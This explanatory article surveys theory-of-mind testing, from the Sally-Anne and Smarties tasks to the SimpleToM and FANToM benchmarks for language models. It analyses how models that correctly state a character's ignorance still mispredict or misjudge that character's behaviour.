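# Theory-of-mind tests for language models and the gap between stated beliefs and actions

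## What is a theory-of-mind test?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Psychologists have tested apes for it since the 1970s and children since the 1980s. More recently, computer scientists have given similar tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many of these models usually answer correctly when asked what a person in a story knows or believes. But when asked what that person will do next, or whether the person acted reasonably, they often answer as though the person knew everything the reader knows.

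The gap between stated beliefs and actions could be a failing of the models or of the questions, depending partly on what a theory-of-mind test measures. Psychologists had argued about that for decades before anyone tested a language model.

### The false-belief tests

The term comes from two psychologists, Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether chimpanzees have the ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly, and because anyone who infers one can use it to predict what others will do. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videos of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as reaching bananas that hung too high or lay outside the cage. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and was correct on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed a purpose to the actor,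 and some knowledge of how to achieve it. They conceded that this first experiment could not rule out simpler explanations, such as that she was completing a familiar sequence or picking what she would have done herself.

There was also a more general problem, which Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. An observer can correctly predict what someone will do without considering that person's mind. Suppose Tom wants milk in his coffee and takes a carton of fresh milk from the office fridge. An observer can predict that he will pour it in simply because the milk is fresh and people pour fresh milk into coffee. Now suppose the milk has gone sour, and the observer knows this but Tom cannot tell from the closed carton. An observer who goes by the state of the milk will predict that Tom tips it down the sink,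 while one who goes by what Tom believes will predict that he pours it into his coffee. The two methods give different predictions only when Tom has a false belief, meaning one that the observer knows to be untrue, so the prediction shows which method the observer used only in those cases.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this reasoning in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified it for autistic children in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), and their version, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard one. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Four-year-olds tend to say the basket, while younger children tend to say the box, where the marble really is.

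The other classic is the Smarties test, which asks children about a false belief they themselves held a minute earlier. It is named after a British sweet that comes in a cardboard tube. Barreau and Morton (1999) describe the procedure in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*. A three-year-old sees the tube and says what is in it. The experimenter opens it, shows that it holds pencils, closes it again and asks what the child had thought was inside. Bloom and German note that younger children typically fail to acknowledge that they had been wrong.

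Researchers disagreed from the beginning about why young children fail these tests. *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987) considered four explanations: three-year-olds lack the concept of a false belief, forget the essential facts, do not share the expectations that give rise to the false belief, or misunderstand the question. The paper concluded in favour of the first. Researchers now offer much the same explanations when language models fail.

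In the standard Sally-Anne test, experimenters ask where Sally will look. This is a behaviour question, because it concerns what a character will do next. Leslie (2000) points out that a correct answer takes account of two mental states, Sally's belief about where the marble is and her desire to have it. Some experimenters instead ask where Sally thinks the marble is. Bloom and German mention this variant in a parenthesis, as if it made no difference. The change in wording perhaps makes little difference with children, but it can make a very large difference with language models.

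### From facts to judgment

Between the state of the milk and a verdict on Tom lie several steps, and a tester can ask about any of them.

| Step | In the example | A question about it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The milk is sour | Is the milk sour? |
| What the person could perceive | Tom sees a closed carton | Can Tom smell the milk? |
| Belief | Tom thinks the milk is fine | Does Tom know that the milk is sour? |
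| Belief plus desire | Tom wants milk in his coffee and thinks this carton will do | What is Tom trying to do? |
| Action | Tom pours the milk into his coffee | Will Tom pour the milk into his coffee or throw it away? |
| Judgment of the action | Tom acted sensibly, given what he knew | Tom poured the milk into his coffee. Was that reasonable? |

Later tests differ mainly in which steps of this chain they ask about. In *SimpleToM*, for instance, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ask models about belief, action and judgment for the same two-sentence stories. They consider the judgment question the most demanding because it doesn't mention Tom's state of mind. To answer it, a model has to work out what Tom believes, and from that what he would naturally do, before assessing what he did.

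Judgment, unlike the earlier steps, also involves a standard of conduct. A strict colleague might think Tom should have sniffed the milk first and so answer "not reasonable". That answer counts as an error, even though the colleague has not misread what Tom was thinking.

### What makes a test valid

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most do not require the respondent to represent another's mental state. They proposed two criteria. The first, "non-merging", turns Dennett's point into a rule for designing tests. The respondent must keep the other person's mental state apart from its own. If the respondent and Tom both think the milk is fresh, the respondent can answer "Tom thinks it is fresh" from its own belief alone, so the test does not show whether the respondent represented Tom's belief.

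Their second criterion, "mentalizing", is that no simpler process should be able to produce the right answer. A person who sees someone laughing and says "joy" may be doing no more than recognising a face. Under these criteria, according to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, false-belief tests qualify, while the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people recognise mental states from what they see, does not. (The label is unlucky. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, have since put forward a standard vocabulary in which "mentalizing" means the whole ability and "theory of mind" only the folk knowledge about minds that people bring to it. Research on language models has mostly kept the older usage.)

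The criteria can be applied to a model even though it has no view of the fridge. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, a test built on conversations, argue that the model is in effect an all-knowing observer because it reads the entire text. The model is given the information that the milk is sour, and Tom is not. This information asymmetry stands in for two separate minds. The second criterion is harder to satisfy because language models are extremely good at exploiting patterns of words. If the story says "Tom has not smelled the milk and does not know that it is sour", the model can match the question to that sentence without inferring anything. Kim and colleagues also warn against right answers that share many words with a prominent part of the text.

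Bloom and German argue that even a well-built false-belief test has limits. Besides theory of mind, passing requires a child to follow a story, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a matched test that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. So their failure on the false-belief test may have little to do with understanding minds. Bloom and German conclude that passing a false-belief test is informative, but failing one is much less so.

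That holds for a two-year-old or a chimpanzee, but less well for a language model, which may have met the Sally-Anne story many times in its training text. This is one reason people were sceptical of early claims that models pass false-belief tests. Some test designers now write all their stories from scratch, according to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

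### Knowing a belief and using it

The distinction between explicit and applied theory of mind comes from research on developmental disorders. Hutchins and colleagues, in *Explicit vs. applied theory of mind competence* (2016), studied typically developing boys, children with autism, and children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Explicit theory of mind is what a person can state when asked directly. Applied theory of mind is the ability to use that knowledge on real-life problems as they arise, a definition that *Theory of Mind Profiles in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* takes from Hutchins and colleagues. Some autistic people pass false-belief tests but do not spontaneously act on the same understanding. The cause is less clear, but Hutchins and colleagues attributed autistic children's difficulties to a deeper deficit in representing mental states, not merely to trouble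 applying what they know.

These terms changed meaning when researchers applied them to language models. Psychologists call a standard false-belief test explicit because the child answers a question about a story. Gu and colleagues call a question about what Tom knows explicit and a question about what he will do applied, because the second requires the model to use Tom's ignorance without being told to consider it. By that standard, "Where will Sally look?" is an applied question, so a model that fails the applied questions in *SimpleToM* has failed a test much closer to Sally-Anne than to children's behavior on the playground.

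Ian Apperly, a psychologist who studies how adults reason about other minds, divides this reasoning into three operations. An observer has to infer Tom's belief from the closed carton, store it, perhaps through a long conversation about something else, and use it to predict what Tom will do or decide whether to warn him. Each operation can fail while the others succeed. A direct question about Tom's belief shows whether the observer has inferred and stored it, but not whether the observer would have used it without being prompted.

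Healthy adults also fail at the last step. The best-known evidence comes from the director task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues used in a series of experiments. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves. Some compartments have a back panel, so only the participant can see into them. The shelves hold three candles of different sizes, with the smallest in one of these closed compartments. When the director asks for "the small candle", he must mean the medium-sized one, because he cannot see the smallest. Adults often look first at the hidden candle and sometimes reach for it, even though they know the director cannot see it and would say so if asked.

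Most adults sometimes fail to use what they know about another person's belief, so such a failure does not by itself show that the observer has no theory of mind. The reverse pattern also exists. Bloom and German describe a study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds asked a parent for help in getting a toy from a high shelf. The children named the toy and gestured towards its place more often when the parent had been out of the room while someone put it there. Children of this age would fail the Sally-Anne test, so they adjust to what another person has seen before they can answer a question about it.

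### How researchers test a model

In the usual theory-of-mind test, a researcher gives a language model a text, such as a short story or a conversation transcript, followed by a question and, in most cases, a list of possible answers. The model picks one, and its accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. Chen and colleagues explain the common labels for these questions. "Where will Tom look for the milk?" is a first-order question because it involves one mind, and "Where does Anna think Tom will look for the milk?" is second-order because it involves two. Some tests require free-form answers, which prevent lucky guesses from a list but are harder to mark.

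Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score to expect from random guessing. It is 50% with two options and falls as options are added: the tests that Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compare offer anything from two to fifteen, and with fifteen the chance level is under 7%. Saxena and colleagues also give the discrepancy between knowing and using a simple measure:

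explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

They caution that a gap near zero can mean that a model does well on both kinds of question or badly on both, so both accuracies should be reported with the gap. Unequal numbers of options would also distort the gap. If the explicit questions had three options and the applied ones had six, a model that guessed every answer would show a gap of about 17 points.

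Some scores in this field are far below chance, and they mean something different from scores near chance. On a two-option test with 1,147 questions, the number of stories in *SimpleToM*, guessing produces 50% on average with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a guesser will nearly always score between 47% and 53%. A score of 20% is about twenty standard errors below 50%, so something other than guessing is leading the model to the wrong option four times out of five. Reversing its answers would produce a score of 80%. Three-year-olds make a similar error. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* recounts that they consistently name the wrong hiding place rather than wavering between the two.

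A score below chance does not show what rule produces the errors. The model may be answering from the facts, predicting that Tom will throw the milk away because it is sour. But if "reasonable" is the right answer to every judgment question, a model that tends to find fault will also score far below 50%, whatever it infers about Tom. A score of exactly 50% does not prove that a model is guessing either, because a model that always says "yes" will get that score on a test where half the correct answers are "yes".

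Results also depend on how much a model writes before it answers. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Originally, users prompted for one with an instruction such as "think step by step", but developers train reasoning models to produce one without the instruction. Gu and colleagues liken OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, to an ordinary model with a chain-of-thought prompt. In theory-of-mind tests, a chain of thought makes the distinction between explicit and applied questions less clear. A model that has to say at once whether Tom will pour the milk must account for his ignorance without first stating it. If the model writes three paragraphs first, it may include the sentence "Tom does not know that the milk is sour", which answers the explicit question before the model answers the applied one.

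## What did SimpleToM find?

SimpleToM found a wide explicit-to-applied gap even in leading models. They did much better on questions about what a character believes than on questions about how the character acts, and they were worse at judging behaviour than at predicting it. Both kinds of question were about the same stories, so the gap can't be due to one set of stories being harder. Gu and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, first posted SimpleToM in October 2024, added newer models over the following year, and published the final version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

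### Two sentences and three questions

Each story in SimpleToM is two sentences long. The first gives a fact that would matter to someone, and in the second that person does something ordinary without knowing that fact. For example, one story begins "The can of Pringles has moldy chips in it." In the second sentence, Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier.

A reader has to infer that Mary is unaware of the mould from knowing that the can is opaque and that shoppers don't open food before they pay for it. Gu and colleagues left out words such as "see", "notice" and "believe" so that a model can't answer correctly just by matching words. Some earlier tests contain phrases like "Mei does not notice", which can also make the stories rather strange. Gu and colleagues cite one in which a man fails to notice a power cut while showing a documentary on a projector.

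The model then answers three questions about Mary, each with two options.

| Question | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: is Mary likely to be aware that the can has mouldy chips in it? | Yes / No | No |
| Behaviour: what will Mary likely do next? | Pay for the chips / Report the mouldy chips | Pay for the chips |
| Judgment: Mary paid for the chips and did not report the mould. How is her behaviour best described? | Reasonable / Not reasonable | Reasonable |

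The awareness question is explicit, and the other two are applied. Gu and colleagues put each question in a separate prompt, so nothing in the behaviour prompt draws attention to what Mary knows. The wrong option for behaviour is what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, so a model that answers from the facts rather than from what Mary knows will choose it. The judgment question has a similar trap, because knowingly buying mouldy food would be unreasonable. Its wording also draws attention to the alternative by mentioning what Mary did not do.

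The awareness question is slightly easier than a question about belief, because a model can answer "no" without working out what Mary does believe, which is presumably that the chips are fine. A person would easily infer that belief from her lack of awareness, but a perfect score on awareness does not prove that a model has inferred it.

### Where the stories came from

Many tests for language models reuse the Sally-Anne plot, in which an object moves while someone is away. Gu and colleagues instead began with ten everyday situations in which people cannot find something out:

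- food with a hidden defect
- health products whose effects a buyer cannot check
- goods with pretentious labels
- bad practices behind the scenes at restaurants and other services
- containers that hold something other than what the label promises
- bags and boxes of personal belongings
- second-hand goods with hidden flaws
- wrongdoing that nobody witnessed
- features of the body under clothing
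- locked devices and accounts

The second-hand goods come from economics, where George Akerlof had analysed markets in which sellers know about defects and buyers do not.

Gu and colleagues wrote one story for each situation by hand and used language models to write the rest. In a first round, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each suggested ten sets of people and objects per situation, and each model then turned every set into three stories of increasing severity, for a total of 1,200 stories. In the example the researchers gave the models, a bag of crisps contains mouldy crisps in the mild version, a dead cockroach in the standard one and several fried rats in the severe one. In a second round, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together suggested another twenty sets per situation and wrote 2,400 more stories from the old and new sets.

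The models also wrote both answer options for the behaviour question. Their instructions said that the character was unaware of the key fact, and asked what the character would do next and what they would do if they somehow knew. Gu and colleagues later tested all four of these models, among others. GPT-4o could write what an unaware shopper would do when its prompt mentioned the lack of awareness, but without that mention it picked the wrong option about half the time. This suggests that its difficulty is not in knowing how unaware shoppers behave, though human annotators had thrown out most of the models' drafts before the tests.

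Gu and colleagues recruited those annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Candidates first had to assess five stories of mixed quality, and only 19 of 100 gave answers the researchers accepted. Three annotators then checked each story. They judged whether the hidden fact was unusual, whether the character was unlikely to notice it, whether the first action was likely only from someone unaware of it, and whether the second was likely only from someone aware of it. A single "no" from any annotator removed the story. On the first two points they could also answer "possibly", which did not count against it. Of the 3,600 stories, 1,147 (32%) passed, and with three questions each they make up a test of 3,441 questions. The pass rate for each of the four writers was between 29% and 33%.

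This strict filter gives good grounds for trusting the answers on awareness and behaviour. Three people agreed that Mary would not notice the mould, and that she would pay for the chips only because she hadn't noticed it. But nobody asked them whether paying was reasonable, so the right answer to the judgment question rests on the researchers' own argument that people act reasonably when they do the normal thing given what they know. Most readers will agree with that in Mary's case.

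### The scores

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, from one with a billion parameters to GPT-5. The table shows percentage accuracy for five of them, and chance is 50% throughout. The last column gives the explicit-to-applied gap in percentage points, where applied accuracy is the average of behaviour and judgment.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
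| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 27.5 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 | 23.8 |

The margins of error are at most three points either way. They are probably slightly too narrow because many stories share characters and objects, but the differences are so large that this hardly matters.

All 21 models did better on awareness than on behaviour. Only some of the older and smaller models scored poorly on awareness, such as GPT-3.5, with 36.5%. By early 2024, GPT-4 scored 96.6% on awareness but only 63.0% on behaviour. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 64.4% on behaviour, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's models improved on judgment over the same period, from 19.5% to 40.0%, but GPT-5 still scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

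GPT-5, the newest model in the table, did worse on both applied questions than DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, which is eleven months older. These three are reasoning models, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to answer with a letter immediately, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

The judgment scores are the strangest. GPT-4o scored 15.3%. The right answer is "reasonable" for every story, so it wrongly judged the character's behavior unreasonable in about 85% of them. Claude 3 Opus did so in about 90%. Some much weaker models seem to do better. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6%, while the far larger Llama-3.1-405B scored 10.0%.

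Gu and colleagues suspect that the small models are just guessing, and their figures for Llama-3.1-8B support this. In 33% of stories it got the behaviour wrong and the judgment right, and in 17% it got the behaviour right and the judgment wrong. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect about 34% and 17% from its overall scores. So the small model's judgment of Mary's behaviour appears to be unrelated to its prediction of what she will do. The large models' errors are far too consistent to be guesses.

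GPT-4o also scored near chance on behaviour, at 49.5%, but it probably wasn't guessing, because its accuracy varies widely from one type of story to another. It seems to base its predictions on what the character knows in some situations and on the facts in others.

GPT-4o is nearly perfect on one question and consistently wrong on another. Its average over all three questions, 53.5%, hides this difference and could suggest that the model understands almost nothing about the stories.

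### Which answer goes wrong first

Accuracy on each question does not show whether a model's answers about the same story are consistent. Suppose a model predicts that Mary will report the mould. If it also answered that she knows about the mould, it misunderstood the story, but its answers are consistent. If it answered that she doesn't know, its answers contradict each other.

Gu and colleagues distinguish these cases by checking a model's three answers about each story in the order awareness, behaviour, judgment, and recording the first mistake. Each story then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model first fails at awareness, behaviour or judgment, or gets everything right. A model that first fails at behaviour has therefore correctly answered that the character was unaware.

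The researchers did this for Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The models fail at awareness on few stories, but they fail at one of the two later steps on a large share. Most of the models answer all three questions correctly on only a very small share of stories.

The accuracy scores limit how large these groups can be. GPT-4o got 4.4% of the awareness questions wrong, so 4.4% of stories fail at the first step. It got 50.5% of the behaviour questions wrong, and at most 4.4 points of those can overlap with the awareness failures. So in between 46% and 51% of all stories, GPT-4o answered that the character did not know the key fact and then predicted that the character would act on it. It got 15.3% of the judgment questions right, so it answered all three questions correctly for at most 15.3% of stories. For o1-preview, that share is between 39% and 60%.

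This is the paper's best evidence that the gap reflects inconsistency, because it rules out the possibility that a model makes its behaviour errors mainly on the few stories where it has also misjudged what the character knows.

However, the fixed order assumes that judgment builds on a prediction of behaviour. Gu and colleagues think a person would reason this way, but a model need not. Llama-3.1-8B often judged correctly after predicting wrongly. The group counted as failing at judgment is also much smaller than the number of wrong judgments, because it excludes stories where the model had already predicted the behaviour wrongly.

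### How people do

To test whether people show the same gap, Gu and colleagues collected one human answer to each of the 150 questions about 50 of the stories, five for each situation. People were accurate on all three kinds of question, and their scores fell much less between awareness and judgment than those of the models, including GPT-5.

With only 50 questions of each kind, a human score of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the baseline is too small to distinguish a slight decline from none. But it is large enough to show that people do not behave like GPT-4o, which condemned the character in most stories.

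A less obvious weakness is that Gu and colleagues recruited these participants in much the same way as the annotators. A story entered the test only if three annotators agreed about what the character would notice and do. Similar people would probably agree too, so the high human scores on awareness and behaviour partly reflect how the researchers selected the stories. The judgment score is more informative because no annotator had voted on that question, but it rests on 50 answers.

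### Later runs and newer models

Two other groups published SimpleToM results in October 2026. Saxena and colleagues tested three models whose weights anyone can download. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 297 of the SimpleToM stories, as part of a comparison across nine theory-of-mind tests. A few models appear in more than one of the three papers, so readers can check how stable the scores are. The table gives the awareness score first, then the average of the behaviour and judgment scores.

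| Model | Gu and colleagues | Saxena and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 / 46.6 | 99.4 / 27.5 | 82.5 / 56.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0 / 31.5 | not tested | 91.2 / 40.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 / 18.4 | not tested | 89.6 / 38.0 |

The scores are not very stable. GPT-3.5 is the extreme case, with awareness scores 53 points apart even though both groups used the same dated version of the model. A different selection of stories could hardly produce that gap, so the wording of the prompt and the order of the options are likelier causes. Scoring may also matter, since Saxena and colleagues describe ranking the candidate answers by the probability a model gives them, while Gu and colleagues had models reply with a letter. Qwen-2.5-7B, another small model, averaged 41.7% over all three questions in the original paper and 69.4% in the later one.

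So the exact score of a small or old model on SimpleToM doesn't mean much. The gap itself has replicated more reliably. All three groups find it in Llama-3.1-8B, though its size ranges from 26 to 72 points. In Chung and colleagues' results, all five text-generating models that scored above 80% on awareness scored at least 25 points lower on the applied questions.

Two of those five date from 2026. GPT-5.6-Luna, an inexpensive model from OpenAI, scored 87.2% on awareness and 31.0% on the applied questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 90.2% and 55.4%. So new models can still show the gap. But Chung and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Luna at a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off, and neither represents the top of the range. GPT-5 is the most recent leading model with results on SimpleToM, so it is unknown how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

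Chung and colleagues' paper mainly studies Jev, a system that picks one of the options it receives and assigns a probability to each, instead of writing text. Jev shows the same pattern, with 89.2% on awareness and 44.1% on the applied questions. Its probabilities also provide a measure of confidence, which the other results lack. On SimpleToM, Jev gave 418 of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and 35% of those were wrong. At the same level of confidence, its error rate was below 10% on seven of the other eight tests.

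One of the smallest models in the same study had the reverse pattern. OpenJev-0.6B got 83.5% of the applied questions right, far more than GPT-5.6-Luna, but only 3.7% of the awareness questions. It nearly always answered that the character knew about the mould or the snag, yet it predicted and excused the behaviour of someone who didn't know. A high score on the applied questions therefore doesn't prove that a model has taken the character's ignorance into account, which is another reason to look at all three scores together.

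### The assistant and the judge

Gu and colleagues give two invented examples of the harm such errors could do. In the first, Matt, a professional athlete, often has dinner at a burger restaurant. Its supplies are contaminated with a growth hormone, but the owners keep selling the burgers to save money. Matt's AI assistant has read complaints about the contamination. If it predicts that Matt will refuse the burger because of the hormone, it has no reason to warn him. He eats it, fails a surprise blood test and is accused of doping, and the assistant may itself conclude that he took the hormone on purpose.

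In the second example, an AI judge hears the case of Alice, who buys carrots and packs them in her husband's lunch. She doesn't know they are contaminated with *E. coli*, and he dies. If the judge assumes Alice knew about the bacteria, it will find her responsible for his death. Courts in common-law countries often require a guilty mind as well as a guilty act to convict, so Alice's ignorance could determine the verdict.

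In both of Gu and colleagues' examples, the AI wrongly assumes that Matt or Alice knew. Recent models rarely make that mistake about awareness when asked directly. The experiment's results point to a different failure, which would be harder to catch. If Matt's coach asked the assistant whether Matt knew about the hormone, it would probably answer correctly. But if nobody asked, it might still fail to warn Matt. Testing the assistant beforehand with questions about who knows what would not reveal this problem.

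For this reason the assistant seems the more worrying of the two. In a trial, the lawyers would argue about what Alice knew, which would prompt the judge to consider it. An assistant usually gets no such prompt. Gu (2024), in *Applying theory of mind*, similarly argues that a robust model should do well on SimpleToM without hints, so that it can apply this kind of reasoning on its own whenever a situation calls for it. But SimpleToM covers only part of what Matt's assistant would need. A model taking the test predicts someone else's behavior and judges whether it was reasonable, but never has to decide whether to warn anyone.

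## What did FANToM find, and where do models stand on it now?

FANToM found that language models give inconsistent answers about who knows what. A model could correctly choose "Kailey does not know the breed" from two options and then name Kailey when asked to list everyone who knew the breed. In 2023, the best off-the-shelf model got every question right in 26.6% of question sets, compared with 87.5% for people. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4%.

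FANToM has no questions about what anyone will do, so it doesn't measure the explicit-to-applied gap. In effect, it tests whether a model answers different forms of SimpleToM's awareness question consistently. A model could pass all of FANToM and still wrongly predict that Mary will report the mouldy Pringles. But SimpleToM's near-perfect awareness scores come from two-sentence stories about one person. When several people talk, and some leave and come back, models are much less reliable at explicit theory of mind too.

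### Kailey and Linda's dog

Kim and colleagues built FANToM from 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. The conversations are small talk among up to five people at a time, on topics such as pets and retirement. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote them from templates that made characters leave for one of 64 reasons, such as an expiring parking meter or a pet that needs attention.

FANToM deliberately uses conversations. Kim (2023) points out in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?* that, unlike many test stories, they contain no explicit hints about what each person knows. A model has to notice that someone has left and work out what they missed.

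In the paper's main example, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, David and Sally learn that Linda's new dog is a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey returns. The fact question is "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", and the paper bases six types of theory-of-mind question on it.

| Question type | In the example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free response | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
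| Belief, multiple choice | The same question, with two options: she believes it is a golden retriever, or she does not know the breed | She does not know |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer to the fact question? | Yes |
| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
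| Information access, yes/no | Linda has a golden retriever. Does Sally know this? | Yes |

For the answerability questions, a model has to find the breed and then decide who knows it. The information-access questions supply the breed, so the model only has to decide who knows it. The yes/no questions cover every character in turn, including Kailey. Some belief questions are second-order, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the dog.

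Kim and colleagues also made the wrong answer to the belief question share more words with the conversation than the right answer does. A model that relies on matching words will therefore tend to answer that Kailey thinks the dog is a golden retriever.

Kailey is only ignorant, but some other absent characters end up with a false belief. In a conversation about exercise, Anna says she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit, but Gina is away and misses this. After Gina returns, Anna says that upbeat songs motivate her. The expected answer is that Gina thinks Anna motivated herself with music.

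### One score for a whole set

All six question types depend on who was there when the breed came up, so someone who has worked that out should be able to answer in any format. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory theory of mind" when a model answers some of these questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning.

On the leaderboard that Kim and colleagues published with their code, Claude 3 Opus got 79.2% of the multiple-choice belief questions right but only 0.8% of the information-access lists. In control conversations, where nobody has missed anything, 96.9% of its lists were right. The simplest explanation is that it listed everybody, whether or not they had been out of the room.

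To detect such cases, Kim and colleagues group the questions about each fact into a set and report an "All" score, the share of sets in which every answer is right. This score leaves out the free-response question, which is harder to mark, but a stricter version called "All*" includes it. Based on the paper's totals, the average set has two multiple-choice belief questions, two questions that ask for a list, and nearly eight yes/no questions, or about a dozen answers.

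A model that answered 95% of the questions correctly, with independent errors, would get all twelve right in only 54% of sets, and one with 99% accuracy would do so in 89%. A low "All" score may therefore reflect occasional errors rather than a particular difficulty with characters who missed part of the conversation. In the control conversations, where nobody had missed anything, Llama 3 70B scored 23.2% on "All", compared with 0.5% when somebody had. Absence made the task much harder for the model, but it also failed most of the control sets.

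Kim and colleagues also checked more directly for contradictions by comparing a model's answers about each character. Even with a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 gave consistent answers about only 73.4% of characters. For the rest, it indicated in one answer that the character knew the fact and in another that they didn't.

### The 2023 results

Kim and colleagues tested thirteen models. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of them when given only the relevant part of the conversation. Chance is 50% on the belief question and far lower on the list questions.

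| | Belief, multiple choice | Answerability, list | Information access, list | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| ChatGPT with chain of thought | 58.5 | 45.5 | 36.1 | 3.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 30.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned on FANToM | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 |

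GPT-4 scored well above the other off-the-shelf models but far below people. Its best "All" score fell from 26.6% to 15.4% when it had to read the whole conversation, because it also had to find the relevant passage. Its score also fell from 26.6% in June 2023 to 14.8% in October, even though the dated version of the model and the chain-of-thought prompt were the same.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Flan-T5-XL, a small open model from Google, on some of FANToM's topics and tested it on others. It matched people on the multiple-choice belief question but not on the lists, and its "All" score reached only 53.7%. The multiple-choice question may be easier to learn by rote. The right option is always the one limited to what the absent person heard, so a model can learn to pick that kind of option without tracking who heard what.

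The fine-tuned model's errors were less erratic than its "All" score might suggest. It got all the answerability questions right in 55.9% of sets and all the information-access questions right in 54.4%. It passed 53.7% of sets, which required getting both kinds right, so when it failed one kind it usually failed the other too. Its multiple-choice answers were right far more often than either.

People's errors also cluster. The human scores come from 32 sets, so the percentages correspond to 30 correct belief answers, 29 correct lists of each kind and 28 perfect sets. All eight errors therefore fell within four sets. We would expect this if a student occasionally misread who was in the room and then answered consistently from that misreading, or if the official answers to a few sets were wrong.

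GPT-4 got a dozen answers right in a row in about a quarter of sets, which a model that guessed would almost never do. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that theory of mind "has not yet emerged in any manner" in language models was therefore too strong even when they made it.

### Listing people who were absent

When models made errors on the list questions, they more often included people who didn't know the fact than left out people who did. In the example, this error would put Kailey on the list of people who know the breed. The model's input contains the whole conversation, and it answers as if everyone in the conversation knew all of it.

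A chain-of-thought prompt reduced this error, but most models then left out more people who did know. On the yes/no questions, models were more inclined to deny that an informed person knew something. The direction of the errors depended on how the question was asked, which is good evidence that the models weren't using any stable record of who had heard what. A model with a fixed but mistaken idea of who was present would make the same error in every format.

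On the free-response questions, some models that did better than others on facts did worse at saying what the absent person believed. An early-2023 version of GPT-4 had the highest fact score of any model, 77.6, measured by word overlap with the reference answers, but it got only 29.3% of the belief questions right. The June version scored lower on facts (62.9) but much higher on beliefs (65.3%). Likewise, InstructGPT beat Llama 2 and Mistral on facts but did worse than both on beliefs.

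Kim and colleagues explain this by the similar wording of the two questions. "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" and "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" both lead a model to the sentence about the golden retriever. A model that is good at finding that sentence will repeat it in both answers, unless it also considers whether Kailey heard it. (Whether known facts interfere with reasoning about beliefs more generally is a separate question.)

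Second-order questions were no harder than first-order ones. ChatGPT got 31.1% of the second-order belief questions right and 21.2% of the first-order ones. If it had been working out what Kailey believed and then what David thought she believed, the extra step should have made the second-order questions harder.

### Scores since 2023

Progress was slow at first. GPT-4o, the best newer model on the 2024 leaderboard, scored 2.0% on "All", lower than GPT-4's score a year earlier.

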